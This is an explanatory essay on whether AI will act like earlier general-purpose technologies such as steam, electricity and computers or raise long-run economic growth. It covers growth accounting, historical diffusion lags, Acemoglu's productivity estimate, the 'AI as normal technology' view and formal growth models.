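# Is AI another general-purpose technology or the start of a new growth mode?

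## Two views of what AI will do to economic growth

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually measure it using gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of a country with each item weighted by its price, and divide GDP by population to track living standards. They disagree about how artificial intelligence will affect growth. One group regards AI as another general-purpose technology, like electricity and the computer, none of which changed the long-run growth rate in the richest countries. The other group expects AI to raise that rate, because the number of people has limited growth so far, and machines that can both work and invent would loosen that limit.

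### The 2 percent record

Both groups start from the same chart of income per person in the United States. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2015) put this income at around $3,000 in 1870 and above $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars, a nearly seventeenfold rise that averages about 2 percent a year. It fell by almost 20 percent in four years during the Great Depression but had passed its old peak by 1939. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, extended the chart into the 2020s, and the same trend still fits.

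Growth has varied somewhat around this average. It was 1.76 percent from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. After 1950, it was 2.50 percent until 1973, 1.82 percent until 1995, 2.55 percent during the internet boom that lasted until 2001, and 1.72 percent until 2007. All of these rates are within about half a point of 2 percent.

The United States matters here because it represents the frontier, meaning the richest and most productive economies. These economies grow slowly because they have nobody to copy and must wait for new inventions. A poorer country can catch up quickly by buying machines and copying methods that already exist elsewhere. China did this, and its income per person grew by more than 5 percent a year for decades after 1980. Its growth shows that an economy can build and reorganise quickly, but it does not show that invention can keep up.

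Economists disagree about how far to trust the 2 percent line. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested whether productivity rises by a constant percentage, as is usually assumed, or by a constant amount. Their data across countries and periods favoured the constant amount. If they are right, the percentage growth rate falls as the economy gets bigger, so an AI that held growth at 2 percent would be keeping it higher than it would otherwise have been.

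A longer record, however, suggests that growth could accelerate. Western incomes took eighteen centuries to double, from about $600 a head in the year 1 to about $1,200 in 1820 (in 1990 dollars), then rose more than twentyfold over the next two centuries. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson called extrapolation from the last 150 years the "standard story" and extrapolation from the last 10,000 the "explosive growth story". He gave the standard story more weight for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and gave the explosive growth story increasing weight over longer periods.

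### Level effects and growth effects

Much confusion in this debate comes from mixing up level effects and growth effects. Suppose a new technology takes 20 years to spread and leaves an economy 10 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. Growth runs about half a percentage point above its usual 2 percent during those 20 years, then returns to 2 percent. The economy stays 10 percent richer, but the gap stops widening. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself, which in this example would mean keeping the extra half point permanently.

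| Income as a multiple of today's | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent throughout | 1.49 | 2.21 | 7.2 |
| Level effect: 10 percent richer after 20 years | 1.63 | 2.43 | 8.0 |
| Growth effect: the extra half point lasts | 1.63 | 2.67 | 11.7 |

The two cases are identical for the first 20 years, so even a decade of strong productivity growth cannot show which one is under way.

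Published forecasts often describe a level effect without using the term. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts one forecast of a 7 percent gain over ten years into an extra 0.68 percentage points of growth a year, which would raise annual growth to 2.74 percent for that decade.

Income doubles in 35 years at 2 percent annual growth and in under three years at 30 percent. At the faster rate, the seventeenfold rise in American income since 1870 would take about eleven years. Davidson set the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year, a figure still used in most of the debate. He measured growth in gross world product, the combined output of all countries, which also reflects population growth and poorer countries catching up. On the standard view, he expected it to grow at a little over 2 percent a year, so explosive growth would be roughly ten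 times faster.

### Productivity, general-purpose technologies and growth modes

To see where the 2 percent came from, economists use growth accounting, a method associated with Robert Solow's work of 1957. It starts from an equation for output:

Y = A × M × K^α × H^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, and H is human capital, which is labour weighted by skill. The exponent α, between zero and one, sets how much capital counts relative to labour. A is the stock of knowledge, and M covers anything else that affects how well the economy uses what it has. The product of A and M is total factor productivity. If it doubles while capital and labour stay the same, output doubles. Statisticians do not observe it directly. They measure output, capital and labour, and attribute to productivity whatever output the capital and labour do not account for, so the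 economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance".

Most growth has come from the leftover, which reflects better methods, and far less from more equipment per unit of output. In American private business, output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013. Jones attributes 2.0 points of that to total factor productivity, 0.3 to a more skilled workforce and only 0.1 to a higher ratio of capital to output. (In his accounting, the extra machines that firms install because productivity has risen count toward productivity.) AI could raise A, as earlier inventions did. Unlike them, it could also blur the equation's distinction between K and H, because a machine able to replace a worker is capital that does the work of labor.

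Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term "general-purpose technology" its usual definition in 1995. Such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps getting better and cheaper, and makes it easier to invent new products and processes in the sectors that use it. Steam, electricity and computers are the standard examples. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that AI has all three traits and predicts that the secondary inventions will eventually matter more than the immediate savings. But the definition doesn't specify a growth rate, so a technology could have all three traits and still fit either view of future growth.

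A growth mode is a long period in which the economy grows at a roughly steady rate set by one underlying mechanism. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) divided world history into three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. In his account, some activities are always growing much faster than the economy as a whole, but nearly all of them slow down once the size of that economy limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that total growth speeds up to match it. Hanson thought the pattern only weakly suggested that another such change might come within a century. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* adds that the same history could reflect one continuous acceleration rather than separate modes.

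### What each side holds

On the first view, AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did, and raise productivity in most industries. Any single technology eventually runs into diminishing returns, so the economy needs new ones just to keep growing at 2 percent a year. AI is the next of these technologies, and it will help sustain growth and may raise it for a while. Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, took a similar position on his blog, the Conversable Economist, in August 2026. He accepted that AI would keep improving very fast but still saw strong reasons to expect a modest effect on total growth "for a decade or two, anyway".

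On the second view, every earlier technology needed people to run it and to invent its successor, and a modern economy cannot produce more people by investing more. It could, however, invest in more machines that did both jobs. Those machines would add output and ideas, and some of the extra output could be invested in still more machines. Growth could then rise far above modern rates, much as it rose above earlier rates when industry took over from farming. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, concluded that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly speed growth up about tenfold. They also cautioned against high confidence because of uncertainty about regulation and about inputs that are hard to expand quickly, such as land and energy.

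Many people hold parts of both views. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) said that a career spent studying steady 2 percent growth should bias him towards the first view. He still found the second persuasive over 25 years, if not over five, and called continued 2 percent growth the worst case.

### The positions in between

At the cautious end of the range, growth stays at about 2 percent a year. Even that could be a large achievement for AI, because growth might otherwise slow. In 2021, Davidson put a roughly 40 percent probability on world income per person growing by about 1.5 percent a year or less for the rest of the century, mainly because slower population growth means slower growth in the number of researchers.

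The next possibility is a boom lasting a decade or two. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) collects several estimates of this size for its own model. OECD economists expect AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, and Haskel, who explicitly treats AI as a general-purpose technology, expects 0.1 to 0.5. By comparison, annual growth in American income per person was about 0.7 points higher during the internet boom of 1995–2001 than in 1973–1995, then fell below its 1973–1995 rate. Most of these forecasts therefore imply a boost similar to that of the late 1990s, or rather smaller, over a longer period.

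In simulations with Christopher Tonetti, Jones finds a slow but lasting acceleration in growth. Automation produces ideas, which produce more automation, but the tasks that machines cannot yet do hold the process back. Growth in this model can explode, "but slowly", and the charts run to 2160.

Some scenarios are much faster without quite counting as explosive. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* describes one, based on work by Korinek and Suh, in which full automation takes 20 years and annual growth rises from about 2 to 18 percent. World output would then double about every four years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in a single year. Growth in that takeoff would be far faster than in Jones's slow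 scenario.

Davidson gave only about an 8 percent probability to growth staying above 5 percent for decades without ever reaching 30 percent. He thought this would happen mainly if AI had a strong tendency towards explosive growth but hit a bottleneck partway. That makes a forecast in the middle of the range less of a natural compromise than it looks.

The most extreme view is that growth could become explosive. Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested that growth rates of 30 percent or more are possible by the end of this decade. *The economic alignment problem* builds a scenario on his forecast, with growth of 15 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers output doubling every few years, or even every few months, once AI replaces human guidance and robots replace human manual labor.

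### Three questions that divide them

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts and found that their disagreement about growth came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy once it existed, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the theory and likewise finds that predicted output varies widely with a model's assumptions. Three of those assumptions matter most.

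One disagreement is whether AI needs people to operate it or can take their place. If it needs them, adding more AI to a fixed workforce brings smaller and smaller gains, because each person can operate only so much of it. If it can take their place, each new machine also adds to the workforce, and that limit goes away.

Another question is whether AI can speed up invention. In *AI in Research & Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones distinguishes AI that improves how we make shoes or cars from AI that changes the rate of growth through research, and argues that the effect on research may matter most economically. But there is evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find, so some of any extra research effort would be needed just to maintain the current pace of invention.

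The remaining question is whether the tasks left to people hold growth back. An essential task that machines cannot do is a weak link that limits total output, however productive the other tasks become. The paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix almost instantly, though someone still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Charles Jones accepts that machines may take over such decisions too, but by his account growth accelerates only after they have taken over the vast majority of them.

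## The case that AI is one more general-purpose technology

Electric light, the car, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all mattered enormously, but none of them moved American growth away from its 2 percent trend. People who see AI as one more general-purpose technology expect it to matter too, without changing that trend.

### Inventions that kept growth from slowing

Charles Jones calls this scenario "business as usual". In the passages the Conversable Economist quotes from his article, he begins in the 1870s, when Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric lighting. Fifty years later, electricity had transformed factories and cities, and more great inventions followed. Several of them even automated part of research through better scientific instruments.

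Jones suggests that growth may have stayed steady because great inventions kept it from slowing, and that AI may be the latest great idea that lets 2 percent growth continue "for a while longer".

Timothy Taylor imagines someone learning in 1970 that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper over the next half-century. He doubts that this person would have predicted another fifty years of 2 percent growth.

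Nobody can observe how the American economy would have grown without electricity or computers. The growth record is consistent with new inventions replacing exhausted ones, but also with something else, such as the number of researchers, setting the pace.

Jones himself does not conclude that AI will mean business as usual. In his simulations with Christopher Tonetti, the acceleration in growth depends on the pace of automation. The highest growth rate marked on their baseline path is 3.0 percent if AI continues the historical pattern, and 13.0 percent if every kind of automation improves as fast as computer chips have.

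### What steam, electricity and computers added

Growth accounting gives a rough idea of how much a single technology has contributed. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts applied the same method to steam in Britain and to electricity and computers in the United States. He added up three effects:

- **More equipment.** The growth rate of the new capital, multiplied by the share of national income that its owners earn.
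- **Cheaper equipment.** Productivity growth in the industry that supplies the technology, multiplied by that industry's share of output.
- **Spillovers.** Productivity gains among the firms that use the technology, beyond what they pay for.

American electric utilities show how the first of these works. Their capital grew by 8.8 percent a year between 1899 and 1929, and the owners of that capital earned about 2.4 percent of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.21 percentage points of growth a year.

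The table combines Crafts's results for electricity, from *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), with those for steam and computers, from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003).

| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
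| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computers and communications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. The steam and computer rows refer to growth in output per unit of labour, and the electricity rows to growth in total output. Only the electricity estimates include spillovers. American statisticians also adjusted computer prices for quality, which nobody could do for steam engines. Crafts thought this adjustment added a little under 0.2 points to the computer figures. Without it, computers before 1995 would still have contributed far more than steam, and about as much as electricity did between 1899 and 1929.

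Steam was surprisingly slow to affect the economy. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and the historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower without it. In the published version of his steam paper, Crafts (2004) placed the peak effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. In his working paper, he put the lag at about 80 years, which is the time from the patent to the start of the peak period rather than to its end. For electricity, the lag was about 40 years from the first commercial generating stations.

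The lag for computers depends on when one starts counting. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers had the transistor and the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, some fifty years before the productivity surge. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts thought computers had been quick to affect productivity, and that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much so soon.

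A new technology can account for about half of a decade's growth while the long-run growth rate stays near 2 percent, because the contributions of older technologies fade at the same time. Electricity accounted for 47 percent of growth in American output per person in the 1920s, and computers and communications for about 56 percent in the late 1990s. If AI added a full percentage point a year for ten years, it would match electricity's best decade, but that alone would not show that a new growth mode had begun.

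But Crafts's estimates of how much each technology contributed to growth don't show how much slower growth would have been without it. If Britain had built no railways, investors would have put their money into something else. So his estimates cannot prove Jones's suggestion that inventions kept growth from slowing.

### Why the gains came late

Steam power spread slowly partly because of its cost. A unit of steam power in a Lancashire textile mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £8 by 1870, once better boilers had made high-pressure engines practical. Until then, water was cheaper for many users. Steam did not match water as a power source in Britain until 1830, and even in 1870 nearly half of all steam power was in mining and cotton.

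Other technologies also spread slowly. In *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* (2024), Will Rinehart notes that electricity took about 50 years to replace steam power in the United States. Farmers in the Wheat Belt began using tractors in the 1920s, but tractors took another 20 years to become common in the Corn Belt. Automatic telephone exchanges took nearly a century to replace hand-operated switchboards.

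Cost is only part of the explanation, because factory owners who bought electric motors often gained little from them for years. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, explained why and became the standard account of how a new technology can be widespread and still not raise productivity much.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts running through the building, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. The machines had to stand along the shafts, and the whole system had to turn even when only a few machines were working.

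At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. That saved some energy but left the work unchanged. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. They could then place machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and put up lighter and cheaper buildings. But this meant redesigning the factory, which made little sense while the old one still earned money. Engineers and managers also had to learn to design the new kind.

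The effect was large when it came. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose from 0.5 percent a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3 percent in 1919–1929. David and Gavin Wright found that productivity growth sped up most in the industries that had moved furthest towards unit drive. Electricity added 0.98 percentage points a year to growth in the 1920s, and Crafts, using their results, attributed 0.7 of those points to spillovers from reorganised factories. Without reorganisation, electricity would have added only about 0.3 points a year, even in its best decade.

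In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Wright also applied the lesson to computers and saw signs that a phase of faster productivity growth was coming. The late-1990s boom was already under way when they wrote, so this was only partly a forecast.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned the same idea into a theory of measurement in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units of output. It buys AI software and assigns ten of them to retraining staff, cleaning up data and redesigning its procedures. Output falls to 90 units, and because the firm still employs 100 workers, statisticians record a 10 percent fall in productivity. But the ten workers have been producing a better way of running the firm, which the statistics largely leave out.

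A few years later the reorganisation is complete, and all 100 workers are back in production, making 115 units. Statisticians now record a jump in productivity, although part of the extra output is a return on the earlier investment, which they never counted. Measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson corrected American data for this kind of investment alongside computer hardware and software, they found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure.

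Because of the J-curve, weak early figures are not enough reason to dismiss AI. But the J-curve can also be used to excuse a failing technology, since one that firms spend heavily on and never learn to use would produce the same dip. Telling the two apart requires evidence of the hidden investment, or of firms that have finished reorganising and gained from it. Even a successful J-curve leaves productivity at a higher level rather than growing permanently faster, because the gains stop building once firms have reorganised.

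### AI as normal technology

The most widely read version of this argument about AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they regard as both transformative and normal.

Their main claim is that AI passes through four stages on its way to changing the economy, each with its own speed limit. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan used software as an example in slides for a World Bank conference. Language models were the capability, and AI code editors were the product. Individuals then began making simple apps for themselves, and the last stage might be software tailored to each person.

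Progress at the start of this chain can be very fast without speeding up the end. In a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone. The obstacle is getting many institutions to change together, which better equipment would not solve.

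In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to some readers who had misunderstood their view. Interest in their work surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, a model that disappointed many people in August 2025. They found this strange because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough the next day would have been evidence for or against their view.

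The writer Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, sees self-improving AI as one of the main points in dispute, because such a system might quickly become far more capable than people. In their reply to him, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, in what organisations and laws allow it to do, and that it cannot remove these by improving its own design. They also thought in September 2025 that the field was nowhere near self-improving AI, but their argument does not depend on this.

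This argument is strong on timing but weaker on the long run, and Narayanan and Kapoor say openly that they cannot see past a certain point. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. The argument is also hard to test. If neither better nor worse models count as evidence, one has to watch the speed of adoption, and the two sides disagree even about the current speed. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this criticism. They plan to turn their project for evaluating AI agents into a system that warns when agents have become capable enough to transform real work.

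### Putting a number on the next ten years

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI might add to total factor productivity over ten years. His method uses a result from the economist Charles Hulten. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving.

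Acemoglu used a study of which tasks language models could speed up to estimate that these make up about 20 percent of the economy's tasks. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of these within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. To estimate the saving in labour costs, he averaged the results of two experiments. ChatGPT had cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40 percent, and an AI assistant had made call-centre staff 14 percent more productive, so the average was 27 percent. Labour is only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the saving in their total cost was about 14.4 percent.

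0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

The result is a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered this estimate to 0.53 percent because the experiments had used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and many other tasks are harder.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) and reached a median of 0.68 points a year, ten times as much, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24. They relied on studies that found more tasks within AI's reach, and they expected falling computing costs to make more of those tasks profitable to automate. They also tried a simpler method, assuming that AI would do as much as earlier technologies had. If it matched the computer boom in the United States, it would add 0.8 points a year, and if it matched electrification in Europe in the 1920s, 1.3.

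The formula gives such different answers because it multiplies its inputs, so moderate changes in each combine into a very large change in the total. Only the top row of the table uses Acemoglu's inputs, and the other rows are illustrations.

| | Tasks AI can help with | Share profitable to automate | Saving on labour cost | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
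| Cheaper AI | 20% | 60% | 27% | 1.7% |
| Cheaper and better AI | 20% | 60% | 50% | 3.2% |
| Cheaper, better and more widely useful AI | 50% | 60% | 50% | 8.0% |

Several of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date because AI systems have since improved. The 27 percent saving comes from people using early chatbots and assistants, which suggested text. Baily and colleagues describe newer tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to which programmers can hand over whole jobs like debugging and testing. Jones notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model did better than any human on the company's own two-hour coding exam. The 20 percent figure is also dated, because it reflects what people in 2023 thought language models could do.

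The 23 percent figure is out of date for a different reason. It comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) and depends on what such systems cost at the time. Computing has become much cheaper since. According to Baily and colleagues, the chips Nvidia introduced in 2024 produced about four times as much text per second as the previous generation for similar power. Newer models offset some of that saving by using more computing on each answer.

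Acemoglu's estimate is therefore best understood as what the AI of 2023 would add if it spread at a moderate pace. It looks too low as a ceiling on the next ten years. But high exam scores don't show how much AI cuts costs, and no one should replace his 27 percent figure for cost savings with a much larger one until firms report savings that large.

Even the most generous row of the table gives only a level effect, a deeper limitation that also applies to Aghion and Bunel's use of the formula. Acemoglu left out the possibility of AI transforming scientific research because he thought this unlikely to matter much within ten years. That is reasonable for a ten-year forecast, but his result therefore cannot be evidence against a new growth mode later on.

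### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), economists Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto of the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board asked what kind of invention generative AI is and compared it with three older ones.

The light bulb made almost all work easier and safer, but its direct benefit was a one-time rise in productivity. The dynamo, which generates electricity from mechanical power, kept improving and led to other inventions, including the redesigned factory. Each of these raised growth temporarily, and because their effects overlapped, growth stayed higher for longer. The microscope made research itself more productive. Such a tool is known as an "invention in the method of invention."

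Researchers applied the usual definition of a general-purpose technology to decide whether generative AI resembles the dynamo, and they updated their evidence in spring 2026.

AI has spread widely, but most people are not yet using it intensively. Estimates of how many firms use it vary greatly. The US Census Bureau found that about 17 percent did in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88 percent in November 2025. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample, which consists mostly of small firms, while McKinsey's respondents are mainly from large ones. Gallup found that half of workers had used AI at work, but only 13 percent used it every day.

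The evidence of related inventions is a list of products, such as coding assistants, software for robots and agents that handle medical paperwork. Continued improvement is easier to measure. In 2007, a $349 graphics chip could do 0.3 trillion operations a second, while in 2024 a $299 chip could do 15.1 trillion. The cost of training a language model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024.

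They concluded that generative AI probably resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, and expected a "noteworthy increase" in labour productivity. The evidence is much better for some parts of this argument than for others. The fall in chip prices has been measured. The many new products show that companies are experimenting, but not that the experiments will be profitable. For research, they relied partly on counts of patents and company calls that mention AI, which indicate interest more than discoveries.

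They also gave several reasons for caution, one of which is close to Jones's scenario. Machine learning and other digital technologies have already contributed to recent productivity growth, and their effect may now be fading. If so, generative AI would have to contribute as much as they did just to keep growth at its current rate, so a technology could pass every part of the test and still leave the growth rate unchanged.

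### Muscle, calculation and judgement

Critics of this view say all these comparisons miss what is new about AI. Engines replaced muscle and computers replaced calculation, which left people free to do work that needed judgement. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what people will do when machines take over from brains as well. It argues that "normal" is the wrong word for AI if AI can eventually do most human work.

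One reply is that earlier computing technology raised similar expectations. In the 1960s President Lyndon Johnson set up an inquiry into whether computers might "eliminate all but a few jobs", according to an opinion column in the Gulf Times. Around 2000, John Chambers, the head of the networking company Cisco, predicted that information technology would let the American economy grow by 5 percent a year. Neither happened. Computers took over much mental work, and people moved to the tasks that remained.

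The column also argues that better judgement does not always produce more output. If two opposing law firms both use AI to search every precedent, each prepares a stronger case but neither gains an advantage. The same is true of competing marketing departments. This is a good reason to expect GDP to rise by less than AI's abilities would suggest, but it applies only to work in which people compete against each other. It does not apply to developing a new drug or finding a cheaper way to build houses.

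In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human ability has never been biologically fixed, because people become more capable by mastering tools. AI is one of those tools, so the fair comparison is often between AI alone and people who use AI. People remain part of production as long as they add something to what AI can do alone.

These replies work well for the next decade or so, but they depend on people still having something to add. Every technology in the historical record left most thinking to humans, so there is no precedent for one that does not. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) accepts that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies gradually. But he thinks that if AI came to replace human labour in most areas, the closest parallels would be the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

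The Industrial Revolution complicates the argument for both sides. Total factor productivity in Britain grew by only about 0.3 percent a year between 1780 and 1831, and steam contributed almost nothing for most of that time. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021), Crafts argued that the essence of the revolution was a new method of invention, rather than fast short-run productivity growth. A 2025 article in the IMF's magazine also describes AI as a new method of invention. An economist looking only at growth figures in 1800 would have seen nothing unusual, although the economy was already entering a new growth mode.

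## What growth models of general-purpose technologies allow

Because growth figures can look ordinary while a growth mode is changing, economists also use mathematical models of a simplified economy, adding a general-purpose technology and working out its effect on growth. In most of these models, a single technology makes people richer without permanently raising the growth rate. A lasting rise in the growth rate is possible, but it requires more than the three traits that usually define a general-purpose technology.

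### Inventors who depend on each other

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg built the first of these models in the 1995 paper that set out the definition. One sector develops a core technology, such as the semiconductor, and many others develop applications for it. A better chip makes it worthwhile to design better computers and hearing aids. Those products enlarge the market for chips, which makes it worthwhile to improve the chip again.

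Neither the maker of a general-purpose technology nor the firms that build on it capture the full benefit of their own work. When a computer maker invests in a better design, it gives the chipmaker a reason to improve the chip. Every other user of the chip then gains, but the computer maker earns nothing from their gains. Both sides therefore invest less, and later, than would be best for the economy as a whole.

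This feedback makes an advance bigger, but it does not set a long-run growth rate. Suppose each unit of improvement in chips leads to half a unit of improvement in applications, and vice versa. If a research breakthrough makes chips one unit better, applications improve by half a unit in response, then chips by another quarter, then applications by an eighth, and so on. The responses shrink toward zero, leaving chips 1.33 units better and applications 0.67 units better. The gains would grow without limit only if each response were at least as large as the advance that caused it, which the relationship between chips and their applications does not guarantee.

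Most growth models before Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's paper represented technology as a single number that multiplied output, so any technical advance raised productivity at once. According to Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, the paper's main contribution was to separate technical advances from immediate productivity gains. Later models could then explain how computers improved for years while productivity barely moved.

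### A stall, then growth

Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg applied the idea to a whole economy in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998). In their model, a new technology can make firms more productive than the old one only once they have the inputs that go with it. For example, an electric motor is of limited use to a factory until someone designs machine tools around it.

While inventors develop the inputs a new technology needs, firms go on using the old one. The people working on the inputs are not making goods, so output grows slowly or even falls. Once enough inputs exist, firms switch to the new technology and output grows faster. Then another technology arrives and the cycle begins again.

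Helpman and Trajtenberg thought this pattern might fit the productivity record of electrification, and perhaps that of computers. Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) compared the two in American data and found that productivity slowed more in the computer era. Helpman and Trajtenberg's *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* also modeled industries adopting a technology one after another. Each adoption produced its own cycle of stalling and growing, and the sequence ended in a spell of sustained growth.

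Average growth over many cycles depends on how much each technology adds and how often a new one arrives. If each multiplies productivity by a factor m, and one arrives every T years, average growth is:

ln(m) / T

If each technology doubles productivity and a new one arrives every 35 years, productivity grows by ln(2) / 35 = 0.693 / 35, or about 2 percent a year, where ln is the natural logarithm.

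| Each technology multiplies productivity by | Years between arrivals | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 35 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 17.5 | 4.0% |

Now suppose that AI multiplies productivity by four, but later technologies only double it, as before. Growth averages 4 percent for 35 years and then returns to 2 percent. Income stays twice as high as it would otherwise have been, so even this technology raises only the level of income, not its long-run growth rate. A lasting rise in growth would require every later technology to have a larger effect too, or to arrive sooner. For growth of 30 percent a year, productivity would have to double about every 2.6 years.

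The stall makes the growth record harder to interpret. Suppose output is flat for the first ten years of a 35-year cycle and then doubles over the next 25, growing by an average of 2.8 percent a year. Anyone who began measuring in the eleventh year would see 25 years of unusually fast growth, even though the long-run rate had not changed.

Bekar and colleagues criticise these early models for assuming that new technologies arrive from outside and that only one is in use at a time. They also object to the assumption that everyone recognises a new technology immediately and can foresee its value over its whole life. In fact, steam competed with water power for decades, and few people in 1950 could have known that the computer would spread through the whole economy.

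### Growth from a succession of technologies

The early models had been designed to produce a stall followed by a surge. Kenneth Carlaw and Richard Lipsey instead began with known facts about how technologies develop and looked at what followed from them. Their 2011 model further developed the approach of *Economic Transformations*, the 2005 book they wrote with Clifford Bekar.

Their 2011 model has three sectors. One does pure research, which occasionally yields a new general-purpose technology. Another finds applications for it, and the third uses those applications to make goods. Several of these technologies are in use at once, each improving with time and spreading slowly. Nobody knows what a given amount of research will produce, and a promising technology may fail because it never becomes efficient enough for anyone to adopt. People make the best decisions they can in each period,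 but the results keep surprising them, so the economy never settles into a steady path.

Carlaw and Lipsey ran many simulations. When they stopped new general-purpose technologies from arriving, the existing ones kept improving for a while, but the returns diminished, and growth slowed and eventually stopped. When they let new ones arrive again, growth resumed and continued indefinitely.

Yet they found no consistent link between the arrival of a technology and faster growth. Growth changed visibly only in some cases, such as when two technologies matured together or one was unusually powerful, as Bekar and colleagues think electricity probably was. More often, one technology was gaining while another faded, and their effects cancelled out.

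Growth depends on new technologies but does not speed up when they arrive, because investment has diminishing returns. With a fixed technology, each additional machine adds less to output than the one before. Suppose firms have invested so much that the return on a new machine has fallen from 10 percent to 6 percent. A new technology raises the return to 10 percent again, firms invest more, and it falls once more. The technology has kept growth going, but neither the return nor the growth rate has risen above its earlier peak.

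Charles Jones's suggestion that great inventions kept American growth from slowing therefore has a consistent theory behind it. A calculation by Jones and Tonetti provides some evidence. For American private business, they held the set of automated tasks as it was in 1950 and let capital, labour and other kinds of productivity grow as they actually did. Essentially all growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 disappeared. The calculation covers automation of every kind, not just general-purpose technologies. It also keeps investment on its actual path, although firms with fewer uses for machines would presumably have bought fewer.

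*A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs* describes a related model that can include any number of general-purpose technologies. The model's simulations match the accepted facts about long-run growth, which is encouraging but only weak support for the model, since many other growth models match the same facts.

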